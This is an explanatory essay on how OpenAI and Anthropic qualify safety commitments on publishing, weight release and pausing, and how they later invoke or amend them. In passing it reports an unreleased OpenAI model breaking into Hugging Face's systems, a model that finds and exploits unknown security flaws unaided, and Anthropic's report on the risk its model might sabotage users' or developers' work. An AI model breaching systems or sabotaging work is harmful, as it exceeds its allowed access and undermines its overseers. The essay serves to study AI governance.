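# How safety qualifiers in AI organizations' commitments get invoked to justify reversals

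## The promises AI companies make and where they are written

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote in its 2018 Charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing of research. This wording lets the company share less than it otherwise would. The Responsible Scaling Policy of Anthropic (2023), the maker of the Claude models, obliged the company to pause training whenever its safety measures fell behind its models' growing abilities. Both promises depend on a judgement about safety that the company itself makes.

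AI companies have attached safety conditions to promises about publishing research, releasing models, holding models back and halting training, and have cited safety when changing course. The value of these promises depends on who decides when a condition is met, and on whether those decisions have matched the actual risk.

### Models, weights and access

A frontier AI company trains general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of what anyone can build. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are frontier companies, and Meta, the owner of Facebook, competes with them. Training adjusts a model's weights, which are numbers, until the model writes, reasons or codes well. A large model has many billions of weights, and the finished file of them holds practically everything the model has learned. Anyone with a copy of that file and enough computing power can run the model.

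Most users never handle a model's weights. They use an app, or connect their own software through a programming interface (an API), and the model runs on servers. Because the company keeps the weights, it can scan inputs and outputs, close an account or withdraw the model altogether. In 2023, Anthropic promised that for models above a certain level of danger it would screen traffic automatically, have inputs and outputs kept for at least 30 days, and promptly patch newly discovered weaknesses. These measures work only while requests pass through machines that the company or its partners run.

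With open weights, the company publishes the file for anyone to download. Researchers can then study the model directly, small firms can adapt it, and users can run it without sending their data to anyone. But the developer can neither watch how people use the model nor take it back. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic judged that others could almost certainly undo a released model's safety training through fine-tuning, a short round of extra training, for less than 1% of the original training cost. Anthropic also required a dangerous model to withstand attack by expert testers in every form in which it was offered, and warned that passing might be "difficult or impossible" with the weights released. A company therefore has a stronger safety argument against publishing weights than against serving the same model from its own machines. Theft has much the same effect as publication, which is why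 Anthropic's policy has pages of rules on computer security.

As an intermediate option, a company can release a model in steps or only to selected users. Anthropic gave the example of a model with potentially harmful biological abilities that were also useful in cancer research, which it might offer to a small group of vetted scientists.

### Charters and mission statements

AI companies make these promises in three kinds of document. The oldest and broadest is the charter, which states an organisation's purpose and principles. According to its Charter, OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company commits to spreading the benefits widely, doing the research needed to make AGI safe, and cooperating with other institutions.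 It also says it must stay at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough.

These commitments can conflict. A company that believes it must lead in order to make AI safe has a safety reason to build powerful models and a safety reason to slow down. Apart from one clause about helping a rival that comes close to AGI first, OpenAI's Charter contains no rule for choosing between them. OpenAI also writes that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", but humanity at large has no obvious means of enforcing that duty.

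OpenAI has often revised its mission statement. As a nonprofit, it described its mission each year in Form 990, the tax return that American nonprofits file. Fortune (2026) counted six changes to the statement across nine filings, the last of which, in the 2025 form, removed every remaining reference to safety. OpenAI said the words and the approach had changed to serve the same goal, and Fortune noted that the company still mentioned safety when it discussed its mission online. The deletion is weak evidence about how OpenAI builds its models, but it shows how easily a company can drop a word that outsiders had read as a promise.

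In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published a newer list of five principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) described the tone as more personal, conciliatory and political than the Charter's. By June OpenAI (2026) was telling policymakers that these five principles guided its work. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote that the company would err on the side of caution while uncertain and relax constraints as evidence came in. He also promised to be open about "when, how, and why" the operating principles change. The list does not specify how much evidence is enough to relax a constraint.

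### Release policies

A release policy sets out which version of a model a company will release, to whom, when, and whether as a service or as weights. Companies often state these terms when they announce a particular model, so the promise reaches the researchers, developers and customers waiting for it. In an early and much-discussed case, OpenAI announced the text-writing model GPT-2 in 2019 but held back the full weights for fear of misuse. Altman now calls that fear "misplaced". He also credits it with leading OpenAI to what the company calls iterative deployment, which means putting each new level of capability into use so that society can get used to it before the next one arrives.

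Meta went the other way and built much of its standing in AI on the open weights of its Llama models.

Since 2023, AI companies have put into standing rules much of what they would once have put in release announcements. Anthropic's 2023 policy listed what the company would do for any significant model it offered, including setting rules on acceptable use, providing a channel for reporting harmful outputs, and training the model to refuse dangerous requests.

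### Safety frameworks

Those standing rules belong to the third kind of document, the safety framework, in which a company links dangerous capabilities to the protections it will require. Anthropic published the first one on 19 September 2023. Eleven other companies had published their own by March 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review by Williams and Freund on the research blog of GovAI, which studies AI governance. Meta is among them, and OpenAI has credited Meta's Frontier AI Framework with informing its own criteria.

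Anthropic modeled its AI Safety Levels on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous germs. Its announcement, Anthropic (2023), gave a chess program as an example of Level 1. It placed the chatbots of the day at Level 2 because they showed early signs of dangerous knowledge but were too unreliable to offer much more than a search engine. Level 3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or could act on their own to a limited degree. Anthropic left Level 4 undefined but promised to define it before its models reached Level 3.

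OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023 with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, 2023). Under the framework, OpenAI graded each model from low to critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and autonomy. It could release a model to users only if the model scored medium or below with safeguards in place. The company later said it had wanted to give its staff a guide for spotting progress in capability and planning a response, well before any model came near the most dangerous levels.

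Anthropic and OpenAI both designed their frameworks to address disasters. Anthropic defined these as harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and OpenAI later adopted nearly the same scale. Other policies cover bias, misinformation and other everyday harms, so a company can comply fully with its framework and still release a model that causes these harms.

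Anthropic's policy is also written for a more specific audience than a charter is. The company called the policy a public commitment and promised internal reports to its board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose its directors. It reassured customers that the policy would not disrupt the products they already used. It also compared the new rules to the testing that car and aircraft makers do before a sale.

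A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which a framework calls for stronger protections. For example, in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology if it can give meaningful help to a novice with basic technical training who wants to make a known biological weapon. The next threshold up is "Critical". In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named Astra as the company's first model to meet it, because it can find and exploit unknown security flaws without a person guiding each step.

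A system card, or model card, is the report a company publishes with a new model. It describes what the model can do, where it fails, and which tests the company ran. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI commits to publishing test findings with each frontier release.

For outsiders, the card is often the main evidence that a model stayed below a threshold, and that evidence can be inconclusive. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) stated that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". In response, it published a separate report on the risk that the model might sabotage its users' or developers' work.

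### Voluntary promises, open to amendment

Most of these commitments were voluntary at first. In July 2023 Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies gave the White House pledges on safety, security and trust, and Anthropic and OpenAI tied their first frameworks to those pledges. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes the policy as protocols that the company was "unilaterally adopting". Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since drawn on the frameworks. OpenAI (2026) now has a separate document for its legal duties, but its own framework still includes practices that go beyond the law.

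The main documents appeared in this order:

| Date | Document | What the company promised or changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | OpenAI Charter | To build AGI for the benefit of all humanity and to do the research that would make it safe |
| 2019 | OpenAI's release terms for GPT-2 | To hold back the full weights at first |
| September 2023 | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 1.0 | To strengthen protections at each safety level, and to pause if they were not ready |
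| December 2023 | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, trial version | To deploy only models with a risk score of medium or below after safeguards |
| October 2024 | Anthropic's policy, version 2.0 | More flexible rules and longer gaps between tests |
| April 2025 | OpenAI's framework, version 2 | Two thresholds, High and Critical, in three areas |
| February 2026 | Anthropic's policy, version 3.0 | No more pause commitment; regular public risk reports |
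| April 2026 | OpenAI's *Our principles* | Five principles, with openness about later changes |

The companies can rewrite these documents. Anthropic's board must approve any change to the policy after consulting the Trust, and the company promised in 2023 to publish changes before they took effect. It issued eight versions between September 2023 and May 2026. OpenAI called its framework a "living document" from the start. Persuasion was one of the four areas it tracked in 2023 but not one of the three it tracked in 2025.

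The companies have a real argument for this freedom. Biosafety rules deal with germs that already exist, but the higher safety levels describe systems that nobody had built when Anthropic wrote its policy, and a rule written with so little knowledge may turn out to be useless or harmful. Anthropic called its first version a "current best guess". The company had promised to test its models every three months, and on one occasion in 2024 it finished three days late. It disclosed the lapse itself, argued that the extra days had produced better tests, and lengthened the interval to six months in the next version. The breach was trivial and the reason plausible, but Anthropic had relaxed a deadline that it had itself missed.

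Williams and Freund wrote about the much larger revision of February 2026 and concluded that honesty about real constraints is better than a commitment a company will not keep. They also feared that other developers would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without offering anything in return.

OpenAI's framework is under revision again. On 18 August 2026 the company announced changes to its safety practices after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and after early tests suggested that Astra might be at the Critical threshold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that most of the existing text dated from 2023 and that models were now reaching levels its writers had only imagined. OpenAI had found its rules too narrow, and its *Pacing model development in an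 era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) called for an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the framework, with stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. Six weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document their safety case before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. The company was still working on the framework that would make this a rule.

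## What a safety qualifier is and how to test its use

A safety qualifier is a condition that makes a promise depend on a judgement about safety. For example, a company might promise to publish its research "if it is safe". The company invokes the qualifier when it later gives safety as its reason for holding a paper back.

A company's promise to publish its research "if it is safe" could mean very different things. Before withholding a paper, the company might have to persuade a panel of outside biologists that the paper would help someone make a weapon, or its chief executive might only have to feel uneasy about publishing. Splitting the promise into five parts makes the difference clear.

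### The five parts of a qualified promise

The duty is what the company promises to do or avoid. The trigger is the situation that changes what the company must or may do. The standard of evidence is how sure someone must be that the trigger has occurred, and the decider is the person or body with authority to say that it has. The consequence is how much the duty changes, for how long, and whom the company must tell.

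Here is an invented promise with all five parts. The company will publish every paper within three months (duty) unless the paper would give a novice substantial help in making a known biological weapon (trigger). A trial with novices must show that the paper gives such help (standard of evidence), and three of five outside biologists must agree (decider). The company will then remove the dangerous passages, announce the removal, and review the decision after a year (consequence).

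Real clauses leave more out. In the publishing clause of OpenAI's Charter, the duty is to provide public goods, which OpenAI said included publishing most of its AI research. The trigger for publishing less, "safety and security concerns", is loose. OpenAI did not say what evidence would be needed or who would decide, and the reduction it expected could mean publishing one fewer paper a year or almost none. Because OpenAI phrased the exception as a forecast, it is also hard to tell what would count as abusing it.

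OpenAI's rule on releasing models is firmer. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a scheme through which developers report how they manage risk, OpenAI wrote that a model with a "High" capability score needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize associated risks" before deployment. A model with a "Critical" score needs them before any further development. An outsider can tell what the company must do and what happens if it cannot. The only uncertainty is in the word "sufficiently", which the rule uses instead of a test or a number.

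Anthropic's 2023 pause commitment came closest to a full set. Part of its trigger was numerical, since a model counted as Level 3 for autonomy once it reached a 50% success rate across a list of tasks in the policy's appendix. But the sentence that makes the commitment does not specify who decides.

The table lists these alongside the Charter's promise about a rival that comes close to building AGI first. It shows the gaps in each clause's wording, though a company may fill some of them elsewhere.

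| Clause | Duty | Trigger | Standard of evidence | Decider | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on publishing, 2018 | Publish most research | "Safety and security concerns" | None | None named | Less publishing, by an unstated amount |
| OpenAI on release | Put safeguards in place first | A "High" score | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" risk | None named | No deployment until they do |
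| Anthropic on pausing, 2023 | Keep protections level with abilities | Abilities outrun protections | Partly numerical tests for Level 3 | None named | Pause training or delay release |
| OpenAI on rivals, 2018 | None before the trigger | A safety-conscious rival comes close to AGI first | A "better-than-even chance" within two years, as a typical case | None named | Stop competing and start helping |

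Companies can also soften the duty itself rather than qualify it. When OpenAI called for documented safety cases in September 2026, it described them as an "aspirational north star". Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the goals in its safety roadmap as public goals and "not hard commitments". Neither phrase requires a judgment about whether something is safe, and a company that misses an aspiration doesn't need to invoke an exception.

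Readers can also mistake a company's freedom to pause development for a duty to do so. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause development whenever it thought a pause was appropriate. Any company already has that freedom, so outsiders gain something only if a company says in advance when it must pause.

### Kinds of qualifier

A permission to withhold, such as OpenAI's publishing clause, lets a company share less than it promised when sharing looks dangerous. A company may overuse it, because secrecy also saves work and keeps information from rivals.

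Such a permission can come with strict conditions. Anthropic must publish reports on the risks of its models, and it may redact passages to protect public safety, among other reasons. But it must disclose that each redaction exists and show the full text to at least 200 employees. If a report covers a model able to automate AI research and the redactions would stop an outsider from judging the conclusions, an external reviewer must also read the report and comment publicly on both the risks and the redactions.

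A condition on proceeding lets a company train or release a model only if it judges the risk acceptable, as in OpenAI's release rule. The company gains by finding that the danger is absent or under control, and it invokes the condition by stating that its safeguards are good enough. A critic can consistently suspect the same company of exaggerating danger to keep its research secret and of understating danger to release a product.

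A competitor clause makes a company's duties depend on what rival developers do. The Charter's promise to help a rival is an early example. Under a newer one, Anthropic will delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only if there is "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have such a model. The delay ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information to know whether the clause applies.

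The last kind, the amendment clause, lets the company rewrite the commitment. Companies often signal it by calling the text a living document, as Anthropic does. Altman's version requires OpenAI to be transparent about changes to its principles but doesn't limit the reasons for them. Anthropic comes closer to a limit when it says it will try not to lower its roadmap goals simply because it cannot reach them. The amendment clause matters because a company can use it to change any other qualifier it finds inconvenient.

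### What people call a reversal

A reversal is a change from what a commitment led outsiders to expect, whether or not the wording allowed it. Critics and companies often argue about different things because "reversal" covers four different acts.

A company may simply apply the condition. When OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical threshold, it said the model therefore needed stronger safeguards. Anyone waiting for an ordinary release had reason to be disappointed, but OpenAI had kept the rule and changed its view of the facts. The test here is whether that view is correct.

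A company may instead keep the condition's wording but change how it interprets it. In 2024 Anthropic replaced some placeholder tasks in its tests of autonomy, although on one reading its policy required a formal amendment first. It later disclosed this, argued that the new tests were stronger, and removed the ambiguity. Few outsiders could have noticed without the disclosure, because reinterpreting a policy doesn't change its text.

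Some amendments settle how an ambiguous commitment should be read. In February 2026, Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research depended on AI compressing two years of progress into one. That could have meant doubling the pace of AI progress or doubling the productivity of researchers. In April, Anthropic chose the first reading. In July, it added that the threshold would not be met if AI tools were only offsetting a slowdown from other causes. Both changes made the threshold harder to cross, and crossing it triggers the competitor clauses and the strictest outside review. Anthropic described the April change as mostly a clarification that better reflected its intent. That is believable, though a company has a clear interest in which reading it adopts.

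An ordinary amendment changes the terms of a commitment but keeps some duty in place. OpenAI made one in April 2025, when it replaced its rule against releasing models above medium risk. Fortune (2025) reported that several safety experts praised the clearer risk categories, while others, including former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, raised concerns.

Finally, a company may drop the promise. Anthropic told the British government in 2023 that its commitment to pause was perhaps the most notable aspect of its policy, then removed that commitment in February 2026. The policy had always allowed revision, so the company broke none of its own rules, but people who had relied on the commitment still lost it.

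### The word "safely" in OpenAI's mission

OpenAI's mission statement is harder to classify. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023, which Altman signed in November 2024, gives the mission as building AI "that safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The return for 2024, which he signed a year later, drops the word "safely" and gives the mission as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity".

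OpenAI did not give the word the parts a qualifier needs to work, which are a trigger, a standard of evidence, a decision-maker and a consequence. Nobody could therefore have applied it to a particular model and got an answer. The word still had some force because, as Willison (2026) points out in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, the American tax authority can use the mission on the form to judge whether a nonprofit is keeping to its purpose.

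The word "safely" was a recent addition to OpenAI's mission statement. Willison, a programmer, compared the wording year by year. From 2016, the statement included helping the world build "safe AI technology". OpenAI removed a line about openly sharing its plans in 2018, made building safe AI its own job in 2021, and added "safely" only in 2022, so the word appeared in two of nine filings. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026), the Fortune article on the deletion, wrongly places the word in every earlier filing. The article also prints six wordings, which amount to five changes, not the six in its headline.

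OpenAI's defence is that the newer sentence on its tax form, which omits "safely", predates the one it replaced. OpenAI (2024) dated the rephrasing to 2019, when it took on investors, and said it planned to fulfil the mission mainly by trying to build safe AGI and share the benefits. Its remark that the words had changed to serve the same goal refers to 2019, not to the 2025 restructuring, as Gioino's article suggests. The Charter had used almost the same sentence in 2018, also without "safely". On this account, OpenAI was bringing the tax form into line with its other documents. This does not explain why OpenAI added "safely" to the form three years after it had supposedly settled on other words.

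Ebrahim, the critic who noticed the deletion, argues in *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift* that the edit signals a higher priority for profit than for safety. His case is stronger for the other deleted phrase, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". OpenAI had said publicly in December 2024 that investors on the scale it needed wanted conventional shares, so the phrase no longer described the company well. The evidence for "safely" is mixed, because elsewhere in the 2024 return OpenAI still wrote of AI that "safely benefits humanity" when explaining why it had set up a Safety and Security Committee.

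OpenAI had also just accepted duties backed by more formal mechanisms. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), issued 20 days before Altman signed the form, the committee can halt a release even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. On safety and security, directors of the for-profit company may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The agreement with the California Department of Justice (2025) puts the same rule into the company's certificate of incorporation. Humanity, to which OpenAI says it owes its primary duty, also has a representative, because under Delaware law the state's Attorney General represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit.

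Ebrahim knows of these terms but doubts they will work. He argues that if directors must consider only the mission, and the mission no longer mentions safety, it becomes hard to hold them accountable for safety. The Attorney General's office, however, describes the mission as including "the safe development and distribution" of AGI, a reading that a future attorney general could enforce or abandon. Ebrahim adds that when he wrote, in February 2026, all but one of the board members sat on both the nonprofit's board and the company's, and so would be overseeing themselves. The Delaware terms address this only in part, by requiring at least two separate directors within a year.

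OpenAI dropped a safety qualifier and, in the same season, accepted a committee that could stop a release. The qualifier had never specified who would decide whether a release was safe or what would happen if it wasn't. Outsiders would learn more about OpenAI's conduct from the committee's first decision to stop a release than from the removal of the word.

### How much an outsider learns from an invocation

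The public usually learns that a company has invoked a safety qualifier from a sentence or two in an announcement. The more likely the company would have been to say the same thing if there had been no danger, the less anyone should believe it.

In an invented case, a company has 100 models that it could release openly, and outsiders think, before hearing anything, that 20 of them carry a serious risk. The company withholds 90% of the risky models and, for whatever reason, 60% of the safe ones, citing safety each time. A second company also cites safety to withhold 90% of its risky models, but does so for only 10% of its safe ones.

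| | Loose company | Careful company |
|---|---|---|
| Risky models withheld, of 20 | 18 | 18 |
| Safe models withheld, of 80 | 48 | 8 |
| All models withheld | 66 | 26 |
| Share of withheld models that are risky | 27% | 69% |

The calculation uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. When the loose company cites safety, an outsider's estimate should rise only from 20% to (0.9 × 0.2) ÷ (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8), or about 27%. When the careful company does, the estimate should rise from 20% to 69%.

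A vague clause makes the loose pattern easy. "Safety concerns" exist about almost any model, so a company can cite them about a harmless one without saying anything false and with little risk of exposure. The announcement would read the same whether the company was overcautious or had an undisclosed commercial motive. If the clause named a precise trigger, such as a given score on a published test, someone might eventually repeat the test and check the company's claim.

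Vagueness also harms honest companies. An outsider who can't tell which of the two companies is speaking, and thinks them equally likely, should estimate about 39%. The careful company deserves an estimate of 69% but has no way to get it.

The same calculation works for a condition on proceeding, except that meeting the condition should lower the estimated risk. Suppose a company declares its safeguards sufficient for 95% of safe models and for 80% of risky ones. Its declaration lowers the estimated chance of serious risk only from 20% to about 17%, which gives customers almost no reason for reassurance.

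### Why companies leave terms open

Companies have an honest reason to write vague clauses, even though such clauses are worth so little. Economists and lawyers identified that reason in ordinary business contracts long before AI safety policies existed.

Nearly all contracts are incomplete, meaning that they do not specify what each side must do in every situation that could matter. The parties cannot foresee everything, and some of what they do foresee is hard to describe or impossible to prove to a judge. In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart asked who decides in situations the contract does not cover. They called this power the residual right of control and argued that it belongs to whoever owns the asset in question. They also showed that people invest less in a relationship if the other side can later decide how much they get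 out of it.

An AI company owns its models, so it decides what to do in situations its promise doesn't cover. A start-up that builds its product on open weights, or a researcher who takes a job because of a pledge to pause, has made the kind of investment Grossman and Hart had in mind and has no control over those decisions.

Lawyers have a more favourable account of vague terms. *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design* (2006), by Robert Scott and George Triantis, compares precise terms with loose ones such as "best efforts". Loose terms take less work to write but more work to enforce. They also put off the decision until a court can see what actually happened, so a judge may decide better than the drafter could have.

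Anthropic makes the same argument for its own policy. It says it cannot specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold or which protections will then be enough, and that fixed lists of controls proved "overly rigid". Its experience gives this some support. In October 2024 it concluded that the abilities behind its 50% autonomy threshold did not require Level 3 protections after all, and it made the threshold a prompt for further testing. It also dropped a rule that tests should leave a sixfold safety margin, because the science could not support such an exact figure. A company that kept those numbers might have spent its effort on the wrong danger.

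But the precise number allowed outsiders to see that the rule had changed. The lawyers' argument is also much weaker for voluntary commitments than for contracts. Scott and Triantis had in mind a neutral judge, but under a voluntary commitment the company usually makes the later, better-informed decision itself, and so judges its own exception. Anthropic acknowledges this problem, writing that one developer's idea of good risk assessment may be very different from another's and that outside bodies should ideally decide whose arguments are adequate.

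The argument for vagueness applies to only one or two of the five parts. Nobody can list the dangers of systems that do not exist yet, so it is reasonable to leave the trigger open, and perhaps the standard of evidence. But a company can name a decider, or promise to publish its reasons and review the restriction within six months, without foreseeing those dangers. For example, outsiders know that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, even though nobody has listed the dangers that would justify halting one.

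### Testing an invocation against the risk

Some triggers will stay open to interpretation, so outsiders have to judge each use of a qualifier on its merits. Four questions help them tell whether a use is based on risk.

One test is whether the company stated its evidence when it invoked the qualifier, since a danger described only afterwards can be fitted to the decision. OpenAI does fairly well on this test in its announcement about Astra, where it described a specific ability and said that further evaluations had confirmed an earlier suspicion. If the evidence is itself dangerous to publish, the company can show it to an outside reviewer who is free to comment, which offers more support than the company's word alone.

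One test of a safety qualifier is whether the restriction fits the stated danger. If a company fears that strangers will strip out a model's safety training, it has a reason to withhold the weights but much less reason to withhold its test results. The same test applies when a company relaxes a commitment. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its Level 3 security had to stop. It reasoned that the biological danger at that level came from many people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the safeguards than through theft by an employee. One can dispute the estimate, but the change and the reason for it at least concern the same threat.

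One test is whether the restriction changes when the danger or the safeguards change. Anthropic's first policy allowed for a model's safety level to fall if defences against biological or cyber attack improved. A restriction that stays in place for years after the stated danger has passed probably has another cause, as does one that a company lifts just before a product launch when neither the danger nor the safeguards have changed.

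Another test is whether the company gave anything up. Withholding research is weak evidence of worry because it can require no sacrifice, or even be profitable. Giving up revenue or computing power is stronger evidence. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) put the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of compute, which few companies would accept for show. Such a sacrifice is evidence that the company believes in the danger, but much weaker evidence that the danger is real or that the monitoring works. The absence of a sacrifice proves little, since the safe course is sometimes also the profitable one.

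One good answer can change an outsider's estimate a lot. The loose company's invocations left the chance of serious risk at 27%. Suppose the company states its evidence at the time for 80% of its well-founded invocations but only 20% of its unfounded ones. An invocation with such evidence then raises the chance to 60%, and one without it lowers the chance to about 9%, below the outsider's starting estimate. Further good answers add less than the first, because a company that publishes sound evidence also tends to choose a fitting restriction.

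## Promises to publish research and release weights

OpenAI has reserved the right, in some form, to withhold its work since the week it was founded. It reworded that provision several times between 2015 and 2018, and how much of its later secrecy counts as a reversal depends on which version it is judged against.

### The founding documents

The purpose clause of OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, signed on 8 December 2015, provides that the corporation "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". Open-sourcing a technology means publishing its code and, for a model, usually its weights. OpenAI attached a copy of the certificate to the *Initial Registration Form* (2017) it filed with California's charity regulator.

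The phrase "when applicable" does not mention safety. The founders did not specify what open-sourcing had to be applicable to, so the phrase would cover danger, cost, a licensing problem or a business plan equally well. The rest of the certificate narrows the possible reasons a little by ruling out organising the corporation for anyone's private gain. A purely commercial reason for secrecy fits badly with that rule, though a nonprofit can always argue that it needs money to serve the public. The directors could also change the certificate, because the bylaws in the same filing let the corporation's members vote on any amendment, and the directors are the only members.

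At its public launch on 11 December, OpenAI (2015) announced that it would share any patents with the world and that researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work", whether as papers, blog posts or code. The promise about patents is firm, but the one about publishing describes how OpenAI would treat its staff and leaves managers free to overrule a researcher who wants to publish.

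The launch statement contained a safety qualifier that no longer appears on OpenAI's website. The current version says the founders want AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the statement on launch day for the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with the dangers of powerful technology, and there the sentence ends "as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same ending a day later. The deletion makes the founding ideal sound less conditional and OpenAI's later secrecy look worse, so it was probably an editor tidying an awkward phrase rather than a plan.

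OpenAI made its promise with the fewest qualifiers to the US tax authority in 2016, the year it applied for tax exemption. It wrote that sharing research with the public was "central to the mission" and that it would release its software under open-source licences, according to the Associated Press' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. It also said it intended to keep ownership of any intellectual property it developed. On a California form a year later, OpenAI wrote that it wanted "to openly share its plans and capabilities along the way".

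The most carefully drafted version appeared on an undated "About" page from when OpenAI had 60 full-time staff. The company promised not to keep information private "for private benefit", but it expected to create formal processes, in the long term, for keeping technologies private when there were safety concerns. The promise ruled out commercial secrecy, and the formal processes could have specified who would decide and what evidence they would need, which most such clauses leave out.

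### An email about sharing less

Three weeks after the launch, Ilya Sutskever, a founder of OpenAI and then its research director, explained privately why the openness would not last. His email of 2 January 2016, in the collection Internal Tech Emails, discussed an article on a "hard takeoff", a scenario in which an AI system improves too quickly for anyone to correct a mistake. He argued that if a hard takeoff happened and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, a laboratory that had published everything would make it easy for someone unscrupulous, with enough hardware, to build the unsafe kind. Sutskever concluded that it would make sense for OpenAI to become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that the "open" in its name meant sharing the benefits of AI, but not necessarily the science.

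He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and perhaps medium term "for recruitment purposes", as VentureBeat reported. Elon Musk, OpenAI's co-chairman and an early donor, replied "Yup". OpenAI later published the exchange to show that Musk had understood its mission did not imply open-sourcing AGI.

Sutskever's email is good evidence that OpenAI did not invent its safety reason for secrecy to cover a commercial decision, because he gave that reason years before the company had a product to protect. The email is much less helpful to OpenAI on candour. In the same year that OpenAI told the tax authority that sharing was central to its mission, at least two of its leaders had agreed that it should share less, and one had described the value of sharing at the time as a way to attract staff. A researcher who turned down a better-paid job to publish freely at OpenAI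 would have wanted to know about these views.

### The Charter's forecast

OpenAI announced in its 2018 Charter that it expected safety and security concerns to "reduce our traditional publishing" and to make sharing research on safety, policy and standards more important. Outsiders can check what the company publishes against both predictions. If it publishes fewer details of how to build models and more about how to make them safe, it is doing what the Charter led people to expect.

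The Charter omits both protections on the "About" page: the promise to avoid secrecy for private benefit and the mention of formal processes. But the clause has more legal weight now than it had in 2018. Not For Private Gain's *Update* (2026), by a group that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, points out that the company's 2025 agreements with state attorneys general require it to adopt the Charter as the principles for carrying out its mission. This gives regulators some hold on the clause, although its wording is loose.

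### GPT-4 and its two reasons

OpenAI used the permission most conspicuously in March 2023, when it released GPT-4. It had held back the weights of GPT-2 four years earlier, but this time it also withheld most details of how it had built the model. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) disclosed that GPT-4 was a Transformer, the standard design for language models, trained on public and licensed data to predict text and then refined with human feedback. It gave no further details about the model's size, hardware, training compute, data or training method. OpenAI justified these omissions in a single phrase, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

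OpenAI still published exam results, its software for testing models, a long account of GPT-4's risks and the work done to reduce them, and a method for predicting a large model's performance from much smaller ones. It had used this method to forecast GPT-4's final error rate from models trained with up to 10,000 times less computing power. On its graph of the results, the company set GPT-4's computing power to 1, so that readers could see that the method worked but not how much computing power the model had needed. The account of risks fits the Charter's prediction that safety research would become more important to share.

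Sutskever, by then chief scientist, ranked competition above safety as a reason for the secrecy. He told The Verge that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", according to Vincent, in *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*. He told Fortune that the secrecy was primarily because "it is simply a competitive environment" and OpenAI did not want rivals to copy its achievement quickly, according to Kahn (2023), in *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe for producing magic'*. Sutskever said safety would become important later, as models grew capable of serious harm. He also called the company's earlier openness a mistake and predicted that within a few years everyone would see that open-sourcing AI was unwise.

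In interviews, the company's most senior scientist attributed this use of the permission mainly to reasons other than safety. The sentence in the technical report doesn't show that ranking, and nobody could have learned it without the interviews. The phrase "given both" would fit a decision based on either reason alone, on both together, or on one with the other added for appearance.

Citing both competition and safety also made the decision harder to challenge with later evidence. OpenAI could still have cited competition if GPT-4's design had turned out to be harmless, or safety if rivals had caught up and the secret had lost its commercial value. Evidence would have counted against the decision only if it showed that neither reason still applied, and OpenAI had not written down what would show that for either one.

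A company can avoid this by giving a separate reason for each item it withholds. The number of chips used in training would plainly interest a competitor, and its link to misuse is indirect. A training method might help someone build a dangerous model, so the safety case for hiding it is stronger. Keeping the training data secret may even make a model less safe. Ben Schmidt of the data company Nomic AI told Vincent that people need to know what went into a model to judge where it will fail, and compared GPT-4 to a self-driving car that might never have trained on snow.

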